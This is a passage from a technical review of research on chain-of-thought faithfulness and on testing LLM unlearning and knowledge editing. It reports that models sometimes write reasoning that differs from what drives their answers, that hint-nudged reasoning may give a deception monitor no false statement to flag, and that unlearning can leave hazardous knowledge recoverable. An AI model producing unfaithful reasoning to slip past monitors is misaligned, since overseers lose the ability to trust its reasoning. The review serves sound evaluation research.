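Many of the inconsistent responses were silent corrections, in which a model dropped the flawed argument without identifying the flaw. For the two gpt-oss models, 86% and 88% of the breaks in consistency came right where the model took over from the injected argument. Breaks in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's responses more often came later. In 63% of them, the new reasoning reached one conclusion and the explanation gave another, so someone who read only the reasoning would often have expected a different answer.

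By the definition, a response is faithful only if the argument changes something. If a model identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer, its response is therefore unfaithful, even though it is consistent. Any response that fails only this requirement must be an open correction of this kind. Han and colleagues attribute 75% of Magistral-Small's failures and 69% of MiMo-7B-RL's to this requirement, so much of what they count as unfaithful reasoning in these models may be good error correction.

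Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered MiMo-7B's faithfulness score from 60% to 46%. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that current rewards can make reasoning less faithful, but the score may have dropped partly because the model became better at rejecting bad arguments.

### When recovery shows that the step was not used

Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models usually recover from disruptive edits to their reasoning. They started from 600 maths problems that all nine of their models had solved, made each edit at five points in the reasoning, and sampled eight continuations each time. The edits included wrong steps, invented mathematical facts and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Most models still reached the right answer in most of their continuations on nearly all the problems. Results on science and logic problems were similar.

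Expressions of doubt rose sharply after the damaging edits, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Wrong steps also lengthened the reasoning more than correct ones did. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a correct step written by another model lengthened the reasoning by 1%, while a wrong one lengthened it by 10%. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 8% and 16%. The models were evidently reacting to the error, so we should describe their recovery as robustness rather than indifference. But the researchers used only problems that the models could already solve, and a model may recover less well when it is near the limit of its ability.

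Recovery from a false step doesn't show whether the original step was useful. A researcher can test that by removing the step and checking whether its content returns. If the model works out the same result again, it probably needed that result, even though the final answer didn't change. If the content doesn't return and the answer stays the same, the model could reach the answer without it.

Forcing an answer right after an edit also helps, because it gives the model no time to recover. Xiong and colleagues did something similar by adding a sentence at the end of the reasoning that named a wrong option as the final answer. On GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave that option 77% of the time when it had to answer at once, but only 23% when it could write an explanation first. The sentence clearly influenced the model, and writing the explanation often undid the effect. QwQ-32B gave the wrong option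 only 12% of the time when it had to answer at once and 17% with an explanation, so the sentence had little effect on this model to begin with.

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupt one reasoning step and cut everything after it, so the model can't recover in later steps. They use a corrupted step only if the model assigns it a probability not much lower than the original's. Their score is the percentage by which the corruption reduces the model's preference for the correct answer over the best wrong one. On logic puzzles, the average score was 84 for Llama-3.1-8B but −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B, which answered 99% of them correctly. The negative score means that Gemma's preference for the correct answer grew, on average, after the corruption.

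Gemma's score on this task is far below zero, which means the edit had a considerable effect in an unexpected direction. A score near zero would have been better evidence for Ye and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma doesn't use its written reasoning here. Some of the effect may come from missing steps, since the corrupted reasoning also breaks off early.

### Whether models notice the edit

A model could also recover because it recognises that the text isn't its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as a preference for indie or blockbuster games. They used only questions that the model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They inserted either the start of a response or a whole earlier reply that favoured the other option, and had the model continue. Afterwards they asked the model whether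 someone else had written any of its earlier text.

Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never said that its own text was inserted. It did best on inserted reasoning, which the researchers had to put in the visible part of the response. With this type of insertion, the model moved away from the inserted preference 49% of the time, but in about half of these cases it still said that the text was its own. In another 11% of trials, it recognised that the text was not its own but followed it anyway.

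A model can return to its usual answer without reporting that anything was wrong. An unfamiliar style in the text mainly makes the model more likely to deny writing it, while an unfamiliar preference mainly makes the model more likely to return to its usual answer. How often a model identifies inserted text also depends on how the question is worded. With the most effective wording the researchers tried, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

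*Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), describes models' ability to detect tampering as shallow and inconsistent, and reports that models rarely mention tampering unprompted. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the edited part of a story each had written. All did better than chance, but their success varied considerably depending on which model had made the edit.

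Sometimes a model can detect the experiment from its formatting. Wang and colleagues discovered that their software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the text. Han and colleagues had a related problem with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reasoning they could not edit directly. They put a flawed argument in an earlier reply and asked the model to continue, but the models often treated the argument as the user's, so rejecting it was not the same as correcting their own mistake.

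A model's predictions can change on text it didn't write, even when its output doesn't identify the text as foreign. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In models trained as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. When several models answered the same prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no such difference between its own text and other text before it was trained as an assistant.

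G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token is. When they changed this signal, the entropy changed too. A foreign sentence could therefore, regardless of its content, make later reasoning more variable or lower the log-probability of the original answer.

### Using only the model's own reasoning

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by moving text the model wrote itself. In *Thought Branches*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered general knowledge questions with and without a professor's hint towards a wrong answer. The researchers found 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, put back the first sentence of that chain and sampled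 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

This method is called transplant resampling. Zaman and Srivastava had moved whole chains of thought in this way, but going sentence by sentence shows where the influence enters. As the researchers put back more of the chain, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the biases add up. If so, someone monitoring the reasoning for deception may find no single false statement to flag.

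The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the researchers chose chains that had ended in the hinted answer. Even a chain written without a hint would tend to lead the model back to the answer that chain had reached. Transplanting unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. A comparison across all the chains is more convincing, as it found that the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

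The same study also examined how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant, without inserting or moving any text. For each of eight résumés, the researchers varied the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and sampled 500 chains of thought per name. They reran the model once from every sentence and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They measured each group's effect as the average change in the share of "yes" decisions after the model writes a sentence from that group. For one résumé, a remark that the question was whether to interview the applicant raised that share by 7.5 percentage points. For another, a remark that he was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

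Sentences that favoured an applicant appeared somewhat more often when the applicant had a name that the model favoured. A statistical analysis attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men to the kinds of sentence that appeared. But this analysis only measures how sentences correlate with decisions, so a sentence that merely accompanies a decision can look like its cause. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but resampling showed that it had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

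## How can one check that a model has forgotten something?

Removing a passage from a prompt doesn't affect what the model learned in training. Unlearning is meant to remove a chosen part of that knowledge, called the forget set, and keep the rest. A developer may use it to respond to a copyright complaint or a request to delete private data, or to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

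The surest method would be to retrain the model from scratch without the material, but that costs too much for a large model. In small experiments, researchers can afford to do this and see how a model that never saw the material behaves.

After unlearning, the serious mistake is to conclude from a low score for the old answer that the knowledge is gone. Both rescoring and regenerating can lead to this mistake.

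### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers check for forgetting in four ways: they rescore a reference answer, compare the model's probabilities for a fixed list of options, have the model write one new answer by greedy decoding, or sample many answers. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software library for comparing unlearning methods, covers the three most widely used benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

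TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors invented by GPT-4, so a model can't know about them in advance. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them, often 20. MUSE does much the same with real news articles and books. WMDP, the source of the cybersecurity questions in WMDP-Cyber++, doesn't require this initial training because it tests hazardous knowledge that ordinary models already have.

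| Benchmark | Measure | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Probability of the reference answer | Rescoring |
| TOFU | Truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers | Rescoring |
| TOFU | ROUGE, the overlap in wording between a new answer and the reference | One greedy answer |
| MUSE | Overlap in wording between new text and the original articles or reference answers | One greedy answer |
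| MUSE | Privacy leakage, or whether the probabilities reveal that the model trained on a text | Rescoring |
| WMDP | Accuracy on questions with four options | Choice among fixed options |

### When only the wording is forgotten

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the reference answers less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that has less effect on answers that have already become improbable. Both methods lower the probability of one particular wording, and rescoring measures that same probability.

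*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that rescoring the original answer can miss knowledge the model still has. In one TOFU example, the model is asked what language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original model answered, "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." After unlearning with NPO, the probability score of that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still gave English as the language, answering "She mainly writes in English."

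The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so when the reference token loses probability, other tokens gain it. The likeliest alternatives gain the most. To see why, suppose that training acts directly on the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. One step of gradient ascent then changes the scores as follows:

score of the reference token: falls by η(1 − *p*)

score of any other token *j*: rises by η*p*ⱼ

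Here *p* and *p*ⱼ are the current probabilities of the two tokens, and η is the step size. An alternative with probability 0.3 gets a boost 30 times as large as one with probability 0.01. The likely alternatives are often other wordings of the same answer, so the knowledge remains available. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose a model gives the reference sentence a probability of 0.6, the paraphrase "She mainly writes in English" 0.3, and "She writes in French" 0.1. Unlearning cuts the reference sentence to 0.06. Even if the other two sentences gain only in proportion to their old probabilities, the paraphrase rises to 0.705. Rescoring the reference sentence shows a tenfold drop, but the model still generates an answer with English in it 76.5% of the time, down from 90%.

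To test their explanation, Li and colleagues collected alternative answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. The most probable fifth were the closest in meaning to the reference answers, as rated by a language model. During NPO training, probability moved towards these answers and stayed there. The model's answers after unlearning were almost as close in meaning to the originals, and much closer than a retrained model's.

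Even if we regenerate the answer, comparing it with the reference word by word isn't enough. In the example about English, the ROUGE score fell from 1.00 to 0.20 because the new sentence shares few words with the old one, but a judge that compares meanings would detect that the answer is still there.

Gradient ascent failed differently. When asked about the professions of another author's parents, the model kept repeating "always". It scored 0.00 on probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, which counts as perfect forgetting on all three.

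To address this, Li and colleagues trained the model against its own most confident answers as well as the reference answer. The paraphrases then became less probable, along with the original wording.

### Choosing the wrong option

On WMDP, a model that has forgotten the material should score no better than the 25% expected from guessing. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using biosecurity texts as the forget set. They compared the models' multiple-choice and free-form answers.

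In one example, the original model correctly chose option B. It chose D after unlearning with NPO, and also after unlearning with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal representation of the forgotten texts. The two unlearned models therefore get the same result on the multiple-choice test. In free text, the NPO model repeated the string "@nate", while the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

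Fan and colleagues scored free answers by having a separate language model judge whether each one implied the correct answer. The judge found that 70% did for the original model, 2% after NPO and 16% after RMU, although the NPO and RMU models had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy (28% and 27%). The share was 38% after ELM, which trains the model to respond like a novice in the subject. A larger judge of the same kind and GPT-4o-mini produced a similar pattern, so the differences don't depend on one judge.

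These figures make NPO look more thorough than RMU, but an answer of "@nate" can't imply anything. NPO had pushed the raw scores of all four options down to similar levels, and the model now gave its highest scores to tokens that began garbled text. RMU had mostly changed how the options ranked. NPO also damaged the model's general abilities, especially following instructions and writing out solutions to maths problems, and did less damage to its performance on multiple-choice exams. A researcher who used only multiple-choice tests could miss much of this damage.

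A model may choose the wrong option and then state the right fact in its explanation, so open answers can reveal knowledge that the choice alone does not show. But a test with open answers also needs a second set of questions on unrelated subjects, to check that the model can still write a sensible answer.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the WMDP questions. A model unlearned with NPO chose it more than 90% of the time. But the same model produced gibberish when asked to answer freely, so the result doesn't look like successful unlearning.

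### One answer or many

Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, but people who use chatbots usually get sampled answers. A model may rank a harmless answer first and still give the forgotten one in a small share of samples. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) found that sampling recovered most of the supposedly forgotten information from models treated with leading unlearning methods.

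They propose reporting an upper limit on the probability that the next answer leaks. If *s* of *n* sampled answers leak, the limit comes from a standard formula for proportions, the Clopper-Pearson bound. When none of them leak, the formula simplifies to

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

where α is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. With 100 clean answers and α = 0.05, the limit is about 3%. A model could therefore pass this test and still leak about once in every 34 answers.

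Reisizadeh and colleagues ask instead what someone would learn by repeating the question. Each answer gets a score *S* between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals, and leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers:

leak@k = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)]

Sampling exactly *k* answers and taking the highest score would give a noisy estimate. They therefore sample *n* = 200 answers per question and average over every possible selection of *k* of them. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and *s*₀ = 0, the estimate is

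leak@k ≈ Σ (*s*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ₋₁) × [1 − C(*j* − 1, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose one of the 200 answers reveals the fact completely and the other 199 reveal nothing. Only the last term of the sum remains, and it equals *k*/200. The estimate is 0.005 for one answer and 0.64 for 128 answers. A single greedy answer would probably have looked clean.

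The table shows their results for a small Llama model on TOFU, sampled at a temperature of 1 without top-p. An answer scores 1 if it implies the correct answer and 0 if not. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on material the model should retain, and BLUR-NPO is a refinement of NPO.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
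| Retrained without the material | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods provide only an illusion of forgetting. But the retrained model's score also rises steeply, to 0.622, even though it was never trained on the authors in question, so it must be guessing. Some questions, such as which language an author writes in, have few plausible answers, and 128 guesses will often include the right one.

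The fairer measure is the gap between an unlearned model and the retrained one. For NPO, this gap grows from 0.037 with one answer to 0.123 with 128, so repeated sampling exposes knowledge that mostly doesn't show in a single answer. This effect is much smaller than the rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model throughout.

The same problem affects MUSE-News, where NPO's score rises from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128. One question is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. NPO gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 samples. The retrained model did too, presumably because a number close to 666 is a natural guess.

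RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, samples answers during training and, when one leaks, adds it to the forget set. On TOFU its score is far below the retrained model's, so it avoids correct answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes give by chance. This may be what a developer wants, but it shows that the model has learned to avoid the answers, not whether the knowledge is gone.

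On TOFU, top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With top-p at 0.2, which keeps only the most likely tokens, leakage hardly grew with more samples, even at a temperature of 1. On WMDP, repeated sampling recovered more correct answers from a model unlearned with RMU, but a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% however many answers it gave, because its text had collapsed.

### Measures that confuse knowing with not knowing

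To test the measures themselves, Dorna and colleagues used models whose knowledge they could be sure of. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on the TOFU facts to be forgotten, in formats ranging from questions to biographies, and 30 versions on similar material without those facts. A good measure should score the first group higher.

On ROUGE, a randomly chosen model that knew the facts outscored one that didn't about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model can score well on ROUGE by repeating parts of the expected sentence that have nothing to do with the fact. A test can also miss a fact that a model knows, because the model may not produce it for a particular prompt. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

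Teacher forcing can make facts a model knows almost indistinguishable from facts it doesn't. Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 factual questions and had another model judge whether its answers were right. They then fed it the reference answers and counted how often its most probable next token matched the next token of the answer. The rate was 40.6% for facts the model knew and 37.6% for facts it didn't. Once the model has received "Massachusetts", it can predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

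### The same edited models under both tests

The clearest measurements of this gap come from knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a question, for example to correct an error. An edit succeeds if the new answer appears, whereas unlearning succeeds if the old one disappears. Researchers can score an edited model with teacher forcing and then let the same model answer freely.

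Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared two ways of evaluating six editing methods on three models. The usual evaluation uses teacher forcing and counts matching tokens. Their more realistic evaluation adds instructions to the question, lets the model write until it stops on its own, and has another language model judge the answer. The table gives average success rates on two established datasets and on QAEdit, which they built from ordinary question-answering datasets.

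| Dataset | Edited question: usual test | Edited question: realistic test | Paraphrase: usual test | Paraphrase: realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 77.9% | 35.1% |

Teacher forcing causes only part of this gap, because the two evaluations also differ in other ways. Yang and colleagues also changed one element at a time for Llama-3-8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each column in the next table includes the changes from the columns before it.

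| Editing method | Usual test | Instructions added | Free generation | Judged by a model | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |

Average success across the five methods falls by 63 percentage points from the first column to the last. Replacing teacher forcing with free generation accounts for 19 of these points, and letting the model end its own answer accounts for 20. In the earlier columns, the software cut each answer off at the length of the reference answer, which hid anything after that point. One edited model correctly wrote that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

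How much each change lowers the average also depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without the added instructions, moving from teacher forcing to free generation lowers it by only 4 points. The edited models evidently reproduced the new answer well when the question was worded exactly as it was during editing. They made more mistakes on an unfamiliar prompt, and teacher forcing hid some of those mistakes by supplying the correct earlier tokens.

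Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report results from both tests after 1,000 successive edits to the same model. With Qwen2.5-7B on the MQuAKE dataset, the editing method AlphaEdit scored 98.6% under teacher forcing and 20.1% when the model answered freely. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 91.2% and 60.4%.

The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher than Jung and colleagues' own method, GLIME, under teacher forcing (98.6% against 95.8%). With free answers it scored far lower than GLIME (20.1% against 77.2%) and also fell behind WISE, which had scored only 51.2% under teacher forcing. A few scores were higher with free answers. On paraphrased questions, for example, AlphaEdit scored 36.9% under teacher forcing and 38.9% with free answers on the same model.

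### Asking for the fact in another way

A model may leave a fact out of many free answers to one question but reveal it when asked a different question. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* with 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, including that the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Direct questions name the disaster and ask for the fact. Indirect questions leave out the name and refer, for instance, to the disaster of January 1986. Reverse questions supply the fact and ask which event or shuttle it belongs to. A fact counts as forgotten only if no paraphrase of a question reveals it.

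Direct questions originally detected 92% of the facts in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and 4% after unlearning with RMU on an earlier dataset. When Peleg and colleagues added the indirect questions, the figure rose to 80%, and with reverse questions alone it was 100%. The reverse figure probably overstates how much the model retained, since a model that retains only the fact that Challenger broke apart could answer many of those questions without the details. The indirect questions are better evidence because the model has to supply the fact itself.

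Training on more varied questions helped most methods. With NPO, the share of facts that reverse questions could recover fell from 92% to 0%, but with RMU it fell only from 100% to 96%.

Peleg and colleagues also found that models forgot too much. The original model correctly answered L when asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". After unlearning with NPO on the earlier dataset, it answered C. Testing only with questions about the Challenger disaster would not have revealed this damage.

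Someone may also be able to infer a forgotten fact from others that the model retains. Wei, Niu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, 2025) give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They collect related facts that the unlearned model still accepts with confidence, and have a stronger language model judge whether the target fact follows from them. They found that the usual tests overestimate forgetting by this standard.

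Preventing a model from inferring a fact is a stricter aim than making it behave as if it had never seen certain texts. A model retrained without any statement that Mount Fuji is a volcano could still infer that it is one. That is not a failure if the purpose is to remove one document's influence, but it may be if the purpose is to keep dangerous knowledge from users. Preventing the inference also means removing related facts that the developer might want to keep.

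Finally, knowledge can return when someone changes the weights again. Fan and colleagues compressed unlearned models by storing their weights with fewer bits. On the MUSE books, NPO's score for forgotten knowledge was 2.1 at both full precision and 8 bits, but 30.3 at 4 bits. But on WMDP, compression had almost no effect on accuracy for either NPO or RMU. Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forgotten TOFU material. Many of them learned it faster than a model that had never seen it, which suggests that some trace had remained in the weights.

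## Can erasing a reasoning step from the weights show that the model relied on it?

Deleting a reasoning step from the text leaves its content in the weights, where the model can still use it. Tutek and colleagues therefore unlearn the step from the weights instead. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Contextual faithfulness is how far the answer depends on the written reasoning, which text edits measure. Parametric faithfulness is how far the reasoning matches the knowledge in the weights (the parameters) that the model uses to answer. A model that copies its answer from the last line of its reasoning can score high on contextual faithfulness, regardless of what it would have answered without the reasoning. A model that doesn't need the written reasoning can still score high on parametric faithfulness, though not on contextual faithfulness, if the reasoning accurately describes how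 it would answer anyway.

### Unlearning one step

Tutek and colleagues' method is called FUR, for Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. A model is asked whether eyeglasses, mirrors, a silver bowl or television sets best illustrate refraction, and it picks eyeglasses. Its reasoning contains a definition of refracting as bending light, the question of which object bends light, and the conclusion that eyeglasses are a great example.

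The researchers ask the model each question with and without reasoning, and keep only the questions where the two answers agree. They split the reasoning into sentences and train a copy of the model to unlearn one of them. NPO, the unlearning method described earlier, lowers the probability of the sentence's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers) given the words before them. Unlearning the other words too made the model less fluent. To limit side effects, the training also penalises changes in the model's predictions on four reasoning steps from other questions, and it updates only one type of weight matrix, which earlier research had linked to stored facts.

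After up to five rounds of this training, the researchers ask the modified copy the original question again, without letting it reason. If allowed to reason, it would probably write different reasoning, and they could not tell whether the lost knowledge or the new text had changed the answer. They then start over with the next sentence.

### Three readings in one study

FUR uses rescoring to check that the unlearning worked. The researchers feed the modified model the question and the original earlier steps, then measure how probable the unlearned step still is. They call the relative fall in its length-adjusted probability the efficacy:

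efficacy = [P(step | original model) − P(step | modified model)] / P(step | original model)

The researchers don't aim for 100% efficacy, because a model that could never write the sentence would probably have lost some general fluency. With the settings they chose for Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, average efficacy was 35% on the 30 questions used for tuning. "Erasing" is therefore a strong word for this, especially as the model may still be able to express the same fact in other words.

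To judge whether the model relied on the step, the researchers look at its new answer. They end the prompt with an opening bracket, so that the model's next token is the letter of an option, and compare the probabilities of the letters. If *y* is the original answer, the two scores are

hard score = 1 if unlearning any step changes the most probable answer, and 0 otherwise

soft score of step *i* = P(*y* | original model) − P(*y* | model after unlearning step *i*)

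The soft score rescores the old answer, while the hard score compares it with the new one. Both use the same probabilities for a single letter, so alternative wordings and earlier tokens can't make them disagree. They can still differ because the original answer may lose much of its probability and remain the most probable option, as with greedy decoding. On a yes-or-no question, a fall in the original answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer, but the soft score is only 0.02.

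Tutek and colleagues also had the modified models write new reasoning. GPT-4o-mini judged that the new reasoning supported a different answer from the old in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. But the researchers had selected cases in which the answer changed both with and without reasoning, so we would expect the new reasoning to support a different answer in nearly all of them. The figures therefore don't measure how often unlearning a step changes the reasoning in general.

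### Comparison with adding mistakes

The table gives the percentage of questions on which unlearning a step changed the answer, then the percentage on which adding a mistake to a step changed it.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.6 / 16.2 | 44.3 / 18.0 | 29.3 / 29.9 | 30.7 / 32.3 |
| Llama-3-3B | 64.4 / 31.1 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 48.3 |
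| Mistral-2 | 40.0 / 31.6 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 30.2 |
| Phi-3 | 39.1 / 27.6 | 46.2 / 38.5 | 54.0 / 52.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |

Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues conclude that text edits may underestimate how faithful reasoning is.

However, their version of the adding-mistakes test differs from the original, in which Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the mistake. Tutek and colleagues describe replacing the original sentence with the mistaken one and then asking for an answer, which leaves the later steps unchanged. In one of their examples, the question is whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The altered first sentence describes him as a talented mathematician, but according to the later steps, his lyrics aren't about mathematics and rhyming about numbers is different from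 solving complex problems. These steps still support the model's original answer, "No", so the model may keep it despite the mistake.

Part of the gap between the two tests could therefore come from the later steps rather than from knowledge in the weights. The tests also differ in whether the model sees any reasoning when it answers. A fairer comparison would include a version of the adding-mistakes test with regenerated steps.

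### Collateral damage

Tutek and colleagues checked for side effects with 20 other questions from the same dataset. They called the share of unchanged answers specificity, and chose the strongest training that kept it at about 95% or more. The models also did about as well on MMLU as before the training.

These averages can understate the effect of side effects on the hard score, which needs only one step to change the answer. On the tuning questions from ARC-Challenge, specificity for Llama-3-8B was 97.6%, so a modified copy changed its answer to an unrelated question 2.4% of the time. Reasoning on this dataset has about eight steps. If the changes were independent, the probability that at least one of eight modified copies would change its answer to a given unrelated question would be 1 − 0.976⁸, or about 18%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues note that the score also counts a change after any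 of the five rounds of training, which gives side effects more chances to change the answer.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured the side effects directly by repeating the experiment but unlearning a sentence of similar length from the reasoning for another question. In the refraction example, the model dropped "eyeglasses" after unlearning the step about eyeglasses, but also after unlearning "It could take years or even decades for them to decompose naturally." In another control, they shuffled the words of the real step, which keeps its vocabulary but destroys most of its meaning. The table gives the percentage of questions whose answer changed, averaged over the same four datasets.

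| Model | Real step | Shuffled words | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 67.6 | 51.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.3 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 22.8 | 20.4 | 20.9 |

For the 8B model, erasing a sentence unrelated to the question produces more than half of the apparent effect. On ARC-Challenge alone, the figure for irrelevant sentences was 22.3%, not far from the rough estimate of 18%. The specificity check did not reveal the problem because specificity mostly stayed above 95% in these control runs too.

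The remaining difference of about 14 percentage points is good evidence that the content of the steps matters for this model. It measures reliance only approximately, because some questions may be sensitive to both kinds of unlearning, and unlearning some irrelevant sentences may disturb the weights more than unlearning the real step does. For the 70B model, almost no difference remains. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, but they reused the 8B model's learning rates, which may not suit the 70B model.

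The same problem affects another result that Tutek and colleagues present as evidence of faithfulness. Across models, datasets and learning rates, they found a correlation of 0.935 between efficacy and the share of changed answers. They argue that answers change more often the more thoroughly a step is unlearned. But higher learning rates also do more general damage. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, raising the learning rate tenfold increased efficacy from 39% to 81% and the share of changed answers from 33% to 97%, but it also lowered specificity from 95% to 60%. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would give a specificity of about 50%. With the weakest training on the Sports questions, efficacy was only 0.7%, yet the answers to three of the 30 questions changed.

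Comparing the model's new reasoning with the original requires a similar control. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that the 8B model's reasoning overlapped less with the original after it unlearned the real step than after it unlearned an irrelevant sentence, but the wording changed considerably in both cases.

### What a change in the answer means

Even a precise intervention can be hard to interpret if the step states the answer. Unlearning "Eyeglasses are a great example of an object that refracts light" trains the model against naming eyeglasses in a sentence worded almost like the question. The model may then choose another option regardless of how it reached its original answer. A change of answer after unlearning the definition of "refract" would be more informative, because the definition doesn't mention any of the options.

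FUR also counts a whole chain as faithful if unlearning just one of its steps changes the answer. Tutek and colleagues argue that a single such step shows that the reasoning captures the gist of what the model did. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning changed the answer for about 40% of the chains but only 20% of the individual steps. A reader who trusted every sentence in a "faithful" chain would be relying on many steps whose unlearning did not change the answer.

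People often did not find the steps with high soft scores convincing. Fifteen volunteers with training in language processing together rated 100 steps on how well each supported the model's answer. The correlation between their ratings and the soft scores was only 0.15. It rose to 0.27 without the steps whose removal had made the original answer more probable. Tutek and colleagues conclude that faithful steps need not look plausible to people. Noise may explain part of the weak correlation, since only one person rated each step and the soft scores include side effects of unlearning.

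### What the test leaves out

FUR applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. Tutek and colleagues assume that the model then reasons the same way internally in both cases, but it could reach the same answer in different ways. The restriction also excludes questions where writing out the reasoning changed the answer, which are the ones where the model most likely relied on the text. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-8B was right 81.7% of the time without reasoning and 83.9% with it, so it seldom needed the text.

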